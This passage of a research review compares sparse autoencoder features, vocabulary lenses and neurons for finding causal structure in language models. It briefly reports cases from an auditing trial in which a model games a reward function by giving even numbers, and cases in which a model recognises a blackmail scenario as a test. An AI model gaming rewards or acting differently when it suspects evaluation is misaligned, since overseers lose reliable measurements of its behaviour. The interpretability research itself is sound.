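where $e_w$ is a list with a 1 for token $w$ and a 0 for every other token. Leaving aside the final normalisation, no other edit comes closer, in squared error, to raising the logit of $w$ by $\Delta$ and leaving all other logits unchanged. The test therefore rewarded direct effects on one word. A copying feature or a loop-variable feature could not have taken part, because there is no word to count.

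The SAEs were also at a disadvantage because Bhalla and colleagues replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so the reconstruction error counted as part of the edit. If an SAE fails to reconstruct a quarter of an activation's squared length, the relative edit size is 0.5 before anyone changes a feature. If the total edit size is then 0.9 and the feature's contribution is at right angles to the error, that contribution is only about 0.75. In the published examples for yoga in Gemma-2-2B, a well-chosen edit had a size of 0.9 with the SAE, 0.6 with the logit lens and 0.3 with ReFT-r1. The SAE's figure would have been smaller if the experiment had added the reconstruction error back to the activation.

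The choice of features also handicapped the SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues found features by searching automatically generated labels, and they blame inaccurate labels for much of the SAEs' poor performance. For example, a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes represented beans, so amplifying it produced the word "coffee" only some of the time. Arad and colleagues later found that steering improved when they discarded features with low output scores, which supports this explanation. The SAEs may have contained better features for steering than the ones found by searching labels.

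ReFT-r1's success shows that a learned dictionary can beat a lens even on concepts with token names. But it is trained on labelled concepts, so unlike an SAE, it can't discover concepts that nobody has labelled.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried three concepts that are harder to reduce to one word: religious language, gendered language and French. For the first two, they edited ten logit-lens tokens at once, including "Christ", "Allah" and "holy" for religion. They could not do this for French, although the SAEs had a feature for it, so an SAE ought to have an advantage on this kind of concept. Prompting generally worked better than any edit, especially for French, and none of the other methods was reliable across concepts and models. One failed edit produced the claim that the piano is a "Christian Muslim". However, a single lens direction can represent a language by its name, and when Gurnee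 and colleagues later swapped such directions, the effect depended on the task.

### Different directions for the same word

Bhalla and colleagues found that SAE edits were nearly at right angles to logit-lens and tuned-lens edits, even when all of them succeeded in making the model write the same word. The SAE edits were somewhat more similar to those from probes and steering vectors. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs, probes and steering vectors tend to represent the text so far, while the two lenses represent the next token. This would fit the difference Lee and colleagues measured with Query Lens between what activates a feature and what the feature promotes.

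The lens edit may raise the word's logit directly, while the SAE edit may represent the topic in a form that later layers turn into the word. If so, the feature acts through a path that the logit lens leaves out.

However, the measured angle is weak evidence for this. Each edit direction is $h'-h$, which for an SAE includes the reconstruction error. Suppose a feature's own direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the lens edit. Adding an error of the same length, at right angles to both, reduces the similarity to 0.35. An error several times longer than the feature's contribution could hide most of the agreement.

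A feature at right angles to the logit lens's direction for a token also isn't necessarily at right angles to every other lens's direction for it. Gurnee and colleagues compared the directions that different lenses assign to the same token in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the model, J-lens directions were almost at right angles to the logit lens's. The average similarity then rose to about 0.7 between roughly 38% and 58% of the model's depth. An SAE feature for coffee could therefore be far from the logit lens's "coffee" direction and close to the J-lens's. Bhalla and colleagues' comparison can't distinguish such a feature from one that no lens can read.

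### Contrastive directions

Researchers can also find a direction for a concept by comparing prompts. They average the model's activations over each of two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as English and Mandarin versions of the same sentences, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a contrastive direction, which requires neither a dictionary nor a vocabulary.

In preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, researchers compared these directions with SAE features and random directions. The contrasts were English versus Mandarin, Python versus Haskell, and male versus female. At an early layer, they rotated the last token's activation towards each direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved.

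If later layers suppress small random disturbances but respond to directions they use, those directions should have an effect at a smaller angle than random ones. The contrastive directions did, while SAE features mostly behaved like random directions, whether they were the ten most active on a prompt or chosen at random. In Gemma, the pattern was similar when the researchers measured KL divergence, added the direction instead of rotating towards it, or edited layer 8 instead of layer 2.

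This is evidence that SAE features are not generally the directions the model is most sensitive to, but it's weaker evidence about any particular feature. Switching from English to Mandarin changes the appropriate next token almost everywhere, and a contrastive direction combines everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. An SAE feature may represent something much narrower. The loop-variable feature, for example, could have little effect on most of the activation and still determine one token of code.

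The result resembles the near-random gain that Gurnee and colleagues measured in a different model for SAE features with low lens-kurtosis. The contrastive experiments didn't include lens directions. They also didn't sort features by readability, so they can't show whether readable features would have done better.

### An auditing trial

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens and an SAE as sources of information for an automated investigator, Claude Opus 4.6. The investigator received transcripts of an AI model's behaviour and claims about what the model had been representing internally. It could request a reading of the activation at any token. In one condition, the reading was the J-lens's top 25 tokens from a single layer, about 71% of the way through the model. In the second, it came from an SAE, and in the third, from a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation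 in prose and is trained so that the activation can be rebuilt from the description.

The investigator assessed 18 claims about six transcripts, ten times per claim in each condition. In one transcript, a faulty calculator returned 492 and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without comment. In another, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night and the model replied in Russian. A language model scored each of the investigator's conclusions from 0 to 10, with half the points for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence.

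With the J-lens, the investigator did modestly better than with the SAE on four claims and worse on one. Its scores were close to those with the NLA on four of the six transcripts. On the other two, the J-lens was clearly worse than the NLA:

| Transcript | J-lens | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives an even number when asked for an odd one, because a reward function pays for even numbers | 4.5 | 10.0 |
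| The model replies in Russian to a message in English | 6.0 | 9.9 |

One claim about the Russian reply was that the model had represented the user as Russian before reaching the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no Russian-specific tokens at the earlier positions, so the investigator rejected the claim. For the even number, the J-lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection". The investigator considered this too ambiguous to establish that the model suspected a test.

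These could be cases where the activation contains information that the J-lens misses. But the correct answers came from an earlier study that used NLAs, so the scoring favoured the NLA and would have repeated any mistakes in its descriptions. The scoring also limited what the SAE could contribute, because those answers would not have included anything that only the SAE could find.

The trial also tested only what the investigator could learn from reading each tool's output. Nobody ablated the representation of a Russian user to see whether the model would then reply in English. A poor label could have led the investigator to overlook an SAE feature with a strong causal role. The J-lens was at least as useful to this investigator as the SAE and took far fewer resources, but its small lead doesn't mean that the SAE contained less of the model's causal structure.

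### How much a better lens recovers

In several studies of SAE features, a feature counts as unreadable if the logit lens gives it no clear meaning. This matters more if many of those features would be readable with a better lens.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens on six kinds of prompt in which the model has to compute a known intermediate concept. The concept was always a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The prompts were two-step factual questions, foreign-language questions, arithmetic, rhyming couplets, misspelled words and passages that evoke an unnamed idea.

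Each lens was scored by the share of intermediates that reached its top $k$ tokens at any layer, combined over many values of $k$. The score is 1 if the lens always ranks the intermediate first. The J-lens scored highest on all six kinds of prompt. Its lead over the logit lens was small for factual questions and unnamed ideas but substantial for the other four.

The tuned lens ranked last. It revealed almost nothing in the couplets and the passages about unnamed ideas, where the next token at the tested position was only a line break or a full stop. The lens is trained to predict that token, and this training does little to make it reveal anything else.

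When the model was asked the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in progressively later layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but in the first 58% of the model it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". An SAE feature for Mars in those earlier layers might have looked meaningless through the logit lens but could have been identified with the J-lens.

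The J-lens directions also had larger effects. When Gurnee and colleagues projected out the direction for the intermediate concept on two-step questions, the KL divergence was about twice as large for the J-lens as for the other lenses. Part of this difference may come from the size of the edit, because projecting out a direction changes the activation more when the activation has a larger component along that direction.

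The swaps are more convincing because they have to produce a particular new answer. A random disturbance of the same size would be unlikely to change the answer from a spider's eight legs to an ant's six. In Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, swapping J-lens directions succeeded substantially more often than swapping logit-lens or tuned-lens directions.

These advantages did not require much data. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a J-lens averaged over only ten prompts outperformed both older lenses, and using a thousand improved it modestly. But the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, so a test of how well each lens matches the final output would rank them differently from a test of intermediate concepts.

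Small models may also benefit less from the J-lens. In a small replication on GPT-2, a J-lens fitted on 150 text sequences ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested.

#### The R-lens

The J-lens can still miss concepts in early layers, because its derivatives pass through every later layer and errors can build up on the way. The R-lens changes how the calculation handles some nonlinear steps. For example, it treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant, and when a layer multiplies two values, it divides credit equally between them.

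For example, suppose a layer outputs $xy$, with $x=3$ and $y=2$. An input's credit is usually its value times the derivative of the output with respect to it, which is 6 for both $x$ and $y$. These credits total 12, but the output is 6. Halving each credit gives the correct total. In a deep model, many such double counts can accumulate between an early layer and the output.

The R-lens showed intermediate concepts more often than the J-lens in all but the smallest models tested, and the gap grew with model size. On a prompt asking for the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 in the R-lens but not until layer 14 in the J-lens. Most such concepts eventually appeared in the J-lens too. But at the word "Verona", "Italy" was the R-lens's top-ranked word around layer 5 and never reached the J-lens's top thousand.

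The developers also ablated lens directions for the intermediate concepts in 30 two-step questions. On nearly all models, removing R-lens directions reduced accuracy much more than removing J-lens or logit-lens directions. These edits may also have differed in size.

This helps answer the question Gurnee and colleagues left open about the early layers. At least some of those layers contain concepts that the model could put into words but the J-lens fails to show. An SAE feature that outperforms the J-lens there may only be compensating for the J-lens's errors.

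However, the R-lens changes the rules of differentiation, so its scores are no longer the average change in the logits after a small edit. In the example above, increasing $x$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, as the ordinary derivative predicts, but the halved derivative predicts 0.1. The R-lens may therefore be better at naming a feature but worse at predicting the size of its effect.

#### The J++ lens

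Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further improvement called the J++ lens. The J-lens gives equal weight to every position in its average, including positions with very noisy gradients. The J++ lens instead groups similar activations into clusters, computes a separate average Jacobian $J_\ell^{(c)}$ for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights $a_c$:

$$J_\ell^{++}=\sum_c a_c\,J_\ell^{(c)} .$$

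In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The method also uses the R-lens's modified derivatives and filters out spurious tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it shows intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, but they describe this result as preliminary.

The J++ lens is still a single linear map at each layer, so it can't represent an effect that changes with the context. In the three-axis example, suppose one cluster contains the contexts where axis 2 raises token A's logit by 3, and the other contains those where it lowers the logit by 3. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the lens would give axis 2 a value of $3(0.8-0.2)=1.8$. This is more useful than zero for detecting that the axis matters, but it's wrong in every context. Keeping only the first cluster would give the right value in half of the contexts and the wrong sign in the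 others.

Better lenses should therefore recover many features that look meaningless because of noise or a change of coordinates. They are less likely to recover pointer-like features, whose effects depend on the prompt's content. The shares of readable features that Liu and Deng measured with the logit lens can't separate these two groups, and neither can the low output scores that Arad and colleagues found in middle layers.

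None of these comparisons between lenses includes SAE features. The closest evidence is that the most readable SAE features had higher gain than J-lens directions in the early workspace layers. R-lens and J-lens directions had similar gain in Qwen3.6-27B, which gives no reason to expect that the R-lens would close this gap.

### Single neurons instead of a dictionary

A rival view is that researchers don't need a learned dictionary to find units that drive behaviour, because a model's own neurons are good enough. An MLP neuron computes an activation and adds a fixed output direction, scaled by that activation, to the residual stream. Researchers can ablate it or steer with it, as they can with an SAE feature, but it is part of the original model and has no reconstruction error.

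Researchers turned to SAEs partly because many neurons each respond to unrelated inputs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons are nevertheless as sparse a basis as SAEs. They used gradients to trace how groups of neurons contribute to an output.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this sparsity by ablation. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from the expert layers on each pass, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of the model's predictions therefore depend on a small share of strong activations, although predictions for a few tokens can become much worse without raising the average loss much.

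They also tested whether a written description of a neuron captures its causal role. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and a model then used them to simulate the neuron's activation at each token. For strong activations, inserting these simulated values in place of an ablated neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This test is more demanding than checking whether a label fits the texts that activate a unit, because an inaccurate description would fail to restore the model's behaviour.

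Anthropic Fellows Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They used the J-lens to interpret neurons' output vectors, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

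One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The vocabulary lens reveals this contribution. Learned features are usually labelled from the texts that activate them, and an automated description produced that way for this neuron doesn't include the name.

In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons with trained methods on practical tasks. Steering with neuron output vectors worked about as well as with trained methods. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

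Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. In InceptionV1, an early image model, almost no neurons in the last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames the architecture and weak interpretability tools. He reports that with ordinary architectural improvements, and no change in model size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret. If language models are similar, dictionaries may not be needed to separate their features. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis.

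Measurements by Gurnee and colleagues give some reason to doubt that neurons are the best units for following information between layers. They found that single neurons' output directions have low gain. They also matched each neuron's input weights to the closest direction in a pool that was half J-lens directions and half neuron directions from an adjacent layer. In the workspace layers, a J-lens direction was the best match for 60% to 65% of neurons, so later neurons seem to read directions that many earlier components build together.

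This doesn't contradict the ablation results, because a single neuron can contribute to a concept in a way we can measure and describe even if later layers respond mainly to the combined total of many neurons. But MLP neurons don't include what attention heads write to the residual stream. An SAE trained on the stream can learn directions from both sources, so it may find a copying or attention-directing feature that no single neuron represents.

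The neuron results are therefore stronger evidence against the need for SAEs than against the idea that lenses miss causal structure. Tigges and colleagues' method could in principle describe a neuron that tracks a loop variable, because it doesn't depend on the neuron promoting a word. Shone and Dunlap's interpretations rely partly on J-lens readings, so their method is least likely to explain neurons whose outputs have no clear meaning in the vocabulary.

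## Automatic tasks and explicitly reported tasks

A model can use a piece of information without naming it. To continue a Spanish story, it has to keep writing in Spanish, but it never has to produce the word "Spanish". Automatic tasks like this are a natural place to look for any causal structure that lenses miss, because they don't require a representation that leads to a particular word. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared automatic tasks with explicitly reported tasks that depend on the same information, and edited the same lens directions in both.

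### The language of a passage

The first experiment used eight prose passages, each in a language that is obvious from the text but never stated. Gurnee and colleagues set four kinds of task for each passage. In two, the model had to name the language or answer a question that depends on knowing it. In the other two, it had to continue the passage or say whether the passage switches language partway through. Over the question's tokens, they replaced the true language's J-lens direction with another language's. The results below are for a Spanish passage with a swap to French.

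| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the answers to the first two kinds of task followed the swap on essentially every trial, while the continuations and the detection answers hardly changed. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all four kinds of task. The lens therefore showed the right word during the continuation, but editing that word's direction had no visible effect. The lens may have missed whatever kept the model writing in Spanish.

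With only eight passages, the true rate could be as high as about 31% at the 95% confidence level, even if no continuation had changed. That is still far below the nearly perfect success rate on the reported tasks, so chance doesn't explain the contrast.

The choice of tokens might explain why the swap changed the reported answers but not the continuation. The swap covered the question and left the passage unchanged. While the model writes a continuation, its attention heads can attend to the Spanish words in the passage and to everything the model computed while reading them, possibly including an active "Spanish" direction. The heads could also do this during the reported tasks, but there the edited question tokens evidently determined the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the continuation doesn't depend on the "Spanish" direction at the question tokens, but it doesn't show whether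 the continuation depends on the same direction in the passage. Dehaene and colleagues describe the swap as affecting only high-level, non-routine behaviour, which is true of this swap but might not be true of one that also covered the passage.

Distance from the edit may also matter. The answer "French" comes soon after the question, whereas a continuation runs on for many words, each further from the edit and each adding more Spanish text for the model to imitate. In *J-space, open models*, Elie had an AI agent measure how far the average effect of a small edit persists over later tokens in six open models. At most a quarter of the immediate effect reached the next token, and the effect kept shrinking with distance. These averages may leave out effects that cancel between contexts, but they suggest that the first word of a continuation would be a fairer comparison than the whole text.

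The detection task has a different weakness. A swap exchanges two coordinates, so if the question tokens represent both languages, they will still represent both afterwards. If the coordinates were 5 for Spanish and 3 for French, the swap would make them 3 and 5. The correct answer would still be "yes", even if the model had read it directly from those two directions. Projecting out only the French direction would be a more informative test.

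### The width of a line

The second experiment used eleven passages broken into lines. To continue such a passage, the model has to use the line width to start each new line at about the right column, but it doesn't have to state the width. Gurnee and colleagues compared this task with two others, in which they asked the model for the number of characters per line or for the first letter of that number written as a word. This time, they edited every token position, mapping each number in the forties to the corresponding number in the sixties.

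For one passage, the results were:

| Task | Number tokens near the top of the lens | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | At no position | Line breaks at about the right column | Same line break |
| State the width | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the width | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The other passages followed the same pattern. The stated width in this example should have changed to 66, so the swap was slightly inaccurate, but both answers moved into the sixties.

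Line breaking is a better candidate than the language experiment for something the lens misses. The model evidently used the line width, since it broke the line in the right place, but the lens showed no number. The model must have represented the width in some other form, and earlier research on character counting had described one.

The swap adds less evidence than it seems to, because exchanging two coordinates does very little when neither direction is active. If the coordinates were 0.2 for "46" and 0.1 for "66", the swap would move the activation by only 0.1 along each direction. The number tokens were not among the lens's top tokens during the continuation, so the edit was probably small. We don't know whether the line-breaking mechanism would respond to the "66" direction if it were active. Researchers could test this by adding the direction during the continuation, at the strength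 it has when the model states the width.

The two experiments have different gaps. In the first, the lens direction was active, but the edit did not cover the passage. In the second, the edit covered every position, but there was little to exchange.

### Properties the lens doesn't name

Gurnee and colleagues found other properties that a model uses even when the lens doesn't show their names. They gave the model the same text after either a request to predict the next word or a request to name a property of the text, such as its tense or dialect. In a passage where the next word should be an adjective, the model predicted "unacceptable", but "adjective" did not appear near the top of the lens's ranking at any position. When the model was asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared near the top at three positions. The model's predictions fit the relevant property in every case.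 For example, it wrote "colour" after a passage with British spelling.

In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found information about such properties outside the strongest lens directions. They built a probe for each of four properties by subtracting the average activation on texts without the property from the average on texts with it. They then removed the part of each probe that the J-space could represent with 25 directions. A past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's output by six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the lens ranking.

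Instructions had the opposite effect. When the model read JavaScript code after an instruction to imagine that it was Python, "python" rose in the lens, but the probe for Python code barely moved. Across all four properties, genuine examples moved the probes by three to six standard deviations, while instructions to imagine the property moved them by about one or less.

An SAE trained on these activations could learn a direction like the one for past tense, since a linear probe can read tense from them. But in these experiments, nobody edited the probe direction to see whether the model would switch to the present tense, so the model might have chosen its verbs using something else that varies with tense.

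### Inside and outside the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues did edit information outside the J-space in two other experiments, both requiring the model to report or reason. For the first, they obtained a vector for each concept from the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about that concept. They subtracted the average vector for 100 other concepts, then split the result into a J-space part, which was an approximation built from 16 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's squared length.

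The task was to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. If the model had chosen soccer, the researchers swapped soccer for rugby and checked whether "Rugby" reached the model's top five outputs. The second experiment, described earlier, used 90 two-hop prompts like the spider example. Its J-space part used 25 directions, and a swap counted as successful only if the new answer ranked first.

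| What the swap changed | Naming an item: new item in top five | Two-hop prompts: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The small J-space part therefore had much more influence on reports than the large remainder. The same was true when Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. Adding the J-space part of a concept produced a correct report nearly as often as adding the J-lens direction, but adding the remainder rarely did, even at several times the strength.

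However, the naming experiment rescaled all edits to the same size. The J-space part is about a quarter as long as the full vector, so rescaling enlarged it nearly four times as much as it enlarged the remainder. The comparison therefore measures influence per unit of length, and the difference between the two parts' contributions might be smaller at their natural sizes.

A direction outside the J-space still has lens scores, so the remainder is also not the same as what the lens can't detect. Some of the remainder's effect could come from weaker lens directions.

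The two-hop results are more relevant to SAE features. An SAE feature that represents part of the remainder could affect the answer, but the clamping result suggests that it would do so mostly through directions that a lens can read at later layers. The few swaps that still worked under the clamp may have bypassed the J-space, or they may have used lens directions outside the clamp, which covered only the tokens associated with the hidden concept.

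Gurnee and colleagues report no equivalent split for continuing a passage or breaking a line, where the remainder might matter most. If swapping the remainder of a "Spanish" vector made the model continue in French, even with the J-space clamped, that would be direct evidence that the J-lens misses a cause.

### The fourteen-task ablation

In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues projected out the ten most active J-lens directions at every token position across a band of layers, without choosing a concept in advance. They left in place the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't simply prevent the model from saying its answer. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

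They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks, with unablated Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, for comparison.

| Result of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even with heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a given text (SQuAD), judging sentiment, judging grammatical acceptability (CoLA) |
| Performance well below unablated Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, analogies, Caesar ciphers, trivia questions, summaries, translation, sonnets |
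| Much smaller loss with written steps than without | Mathematics word problems (GSM8K), tested both ways |

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps helps because the model can then read its intermediate results from the text instead of holding them in the J-space. They interpret the other results as evidence that shallow processing survives the ablation but flexible reasoning doesn't.

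But the answer format could explain much of the same pattern. MMLU and trivia questions both test knowledge, but the score fell sharply only on trivia, where the model has to produce the answer instead of choosing it from a list. In all five robust tasks, the model chooses from a few options or copies from the prompt, while in the seven fragile ones it has to generate an answer. So the battery may separate choosing from generating as much as it separates automatic processing from reasoning.

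Ordinary text prediction also requires generating words, but the ablation left it mostly intact. On documents resembling the model's training data, the ablation disturbed next-token predictions much less than two-hop answers. The predictions it did disturb tended to depend on an inference from context, such as the nationality of the botanist a species was named after. In these cases, the ablated model still wrote fluently but made a more generic guess.

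Disabling the attention heads that copy J-lens directions between positions provides separate support for this contrast. It had little effect on next-token predictions but reduced the rate at which the model reported a planted thought from 0.54 to 0.09. Disabling random heads in the same layers did not reduce this rate.

Two tasks with the same answer format would be more convincing than the fourteen-task battery. Dehaene and colleagues describe one such comparison, based on their own suggestion. The model sees sequences in which the first word determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired the model's completions when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. However, the long-gap version may be harder and therefore more sensitive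 to any disturbance. Ablating random directions of the same size would help rule that out.

A task that the model can still do after the ablation may still rely on the J-space, because the ablation removed only ten J-lens directions, fewer than half the number typically active in the middle layers. Conversely, some of the drop in performance on the fragile tasks may have come from losing what other features contribute along the ablated directions.

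### Circular definitions

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as an operational definition of automatic processing. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks don't depend on the J-space can't be wrong. If the swap had changed the continuation to French, writing in Spanish would have counted as non-automatic.

The claim can be tested only if researchers classify the tasks before they intervene. This is possible in the language and line-width experiments, where the instructions alone show whether the model has to name the information or reason about it. The tasks in the fourteen-task battery are harder to classify. Translation could plausibly count as automatic for a fluent model, and an exam question could count as reasoning, but in the results translation behaved like reasoning and the exam question like an automatic task. Gurnee and colleagues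 propose that a model needs the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to the operation the prompt specifies. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will meet this condition.

Reported tasks raise a related problem. The J-lens finds directions that tend to make a model output particular words, so we should expect those directions to influence which word it outputs. In a commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research raise a similar concern that the method favours directions with large internal effects.

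The inferred answers are less vulnerable to this objection. The J-lens direction for "French" has no obvious reason to promote "Franc" or "Victor Hugo" directly, so later layers probably used the language to retrieve the answer. But the objection affects any comparison with SAE features, because the choice of tasks can favour the lens if they require naming a concept, or the SAE if they were chosen because lens edits have no effect on them.

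An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on naming and avoiding concepts shows how much the classification can depend on the layer. They gave the model 63 sentences that each implied a concept, such as one about croissants and the Louvre that implied France. They asked it to name either the country or a country that the sentence was not about. Ablating the "France" direction in the early workspace layers left naming almost unchanged, but the model said "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid it. Ablating the direction in the late workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction.

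Naming the country is an explicit report, but it would count as automatic if we judged it only by the early layers. This means a lens direction can be unnecessary at one depth and important at another, so a failed edit in one band of layers doesn't show that the task is independent of the lens.

The J-lens may also miss some steps of a task even when the model reports the final answer. When the model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping the J-lens direction for the intermediate result 21 with the one for 63 made 133, the correct answer for 63, much more likely. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70. But swapping the directions for 4 or 17 had almost no effect. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside the J-space.

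### Concepts without a matching token

A swap can also fail because the lens has the wrong direction for the concept. In the set of 192 swaps described earlier, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries succeeded at normal strength, compared with none of the 48 between numbers. Gurnee and colleagues found that most failures occurred where the original concept's lens direction was only weakly active before the swap. They suggest that the number swaps may have failed because the model computes with small integers outside the J-space, or because it represents them along directions other than those the J-lens assigns to the number tokens.

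If the second explanation is correct, a vocabulary lens with more accurate directions might still identify the number and change the answer. The same uncertainty applies to the width of a line. In the language experiment, "Spanish" is a suitable label for the reported tasks, but the continuation might depend on something closer to "the text so far is in Spanish", which no single token expresses.

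Results from the template lens, which assigns directions to whole words, confirm that some failures come from the vocabulary. On 112 pairs of hidden concepts, J-lens swaps worked much less often when the concepts took several tokens to write, but template-lens swaps did not show this drop.

Different models also have different vocabularies. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on a partial replication for the same collection of commentaries. They used Qwen 3.6 27B, which has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". The J-lens showed these tokens on ambiguous sentences, including puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry.

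Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally recognised the pun. Steering it away from the Chinese tokens made it write about the health benefits of eggs instead. Across several kinds of wordplay and rhyme, this steering made the model less likely to recognise the context, although no prompt included a question about the sentence's meaning. A lens direction can therefore affect behaviour in a task that doesn't require its word.

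Nanda and his collaborators suspect that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar representations that no single token can reveal. An SAE feature for ambiguity in such a model could seem to capture something vocabulary lenses miss in principle, even though the lens only lacks a suitable token. The evidence is preliminary because the researchers chose prompts on which the Chinese tokens were prominent, ablating the tokens had little effect, and strong steering can disrupt a model in other ways.

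### SAE features on the same tasks

Gurnee and colleagues don't report ablating or steering an SAE feature in the language or line-width experiments, and neither do the invited commentaries. Elie's six experiments concern other questions, such as how the J-lens directions develop during training and whether they transfer between models.

The replication by Nanda and his collaborators didn't include these paired tasks, and its results for lens directions were mixed. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what Qwen reported, and the experiments on multilingual prompts and misspelled words replicated. On two-hop questions, swapping the answer directly always worked better than swapping the hidden concept. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of setup errors or because Qwen is less capable. We therefore can't assume that an open model would show the contrast between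 automatic and reported tasks found in Claude Sonnet 4.5, even before adding SAE features to the comparison.

The closest intervention on a single SAE feature comes from the blackmail scenario mentioned earlier. One feature was most active on scientific and technical prose, which might suggest the label "technical writing", but its top tokens through the J-lens included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model said that the scenario was a test in 10 of 50 responses, down from 28 of 50. The feature influenced an explicit report, but the lens had already indicated what it represented more accurately than the texts that activated it. The experiment did not include a matching automatic task.

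Gurnee and colleagues also used SAE directions as controls when studying how Claude models describe experiences. They weakened the SAE directions that best matched each activation, with edits the same size as their J-space ablation. One version used only the half of the features with the lowest lens-kurtosis. Those are the right kind of features to test, but describing an experience is again a reporting task, and the edits changed whichever features matched best instead of testing the role of any one feature.

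Nanda expects SAEs to capture more of a model's important concepts than the J-lens does, along with more unimportant ones and more noise. Attribution graphs estimate how each part of a computation contributes to the output. Gurnee and colleagues found that graphs built from J-lens directions were markedly less complete than graphs built from learned dictionaries, which is consistent with SAEs capturing more of the important concepts. In the J-lens graphs, most of the influence on the output passed through the part of the activation that the J-lens directions didn't explain. A learned dictionary would account for more of that influence, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the additional features would change the language of a continuation or the position of a line break.

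## Features for counting characters in a line-breaking task

A model can keep track of its position in a line without producing a number. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, does this. They used learned features to find the parts of the computation, then tested those parts by editing them. The later J-lens study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reused the task and also has Gurnee as first author.

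Many emails, court rulings and source files have a maximum line width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a newline whenever the next word wouldn't fit. In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the text stops after "also called", 42 characters into a line. The line is about the element with atomic number 13, so the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it, that word would end at character 51, so the model should start a new line. It gives the newline a probability of 0.79. The word "tin" would end at character 46 and fit.

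To decide where to break a line, the model needs the number of characters already on the line, the line width and the length of the next word. Its input contains none of these numbers, because a token is only an index into the vocabulary.

### Finding the features

Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and interventions without a dictionary and made little progress. They didn't know they had to separate the character count from the line width, or that the model represents the width only at newline tokens. Their first probes also looked for a single direction.

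A crosscoder with ten million features provided a better starting point. Crosscoders are relatives of the SAE whose features can span several layers. An attribution graph for the aluminum prompt included two features that were active on the word "called". One seemed to respond between characters 35 and 55 of a line, and the other between 45 and 65.

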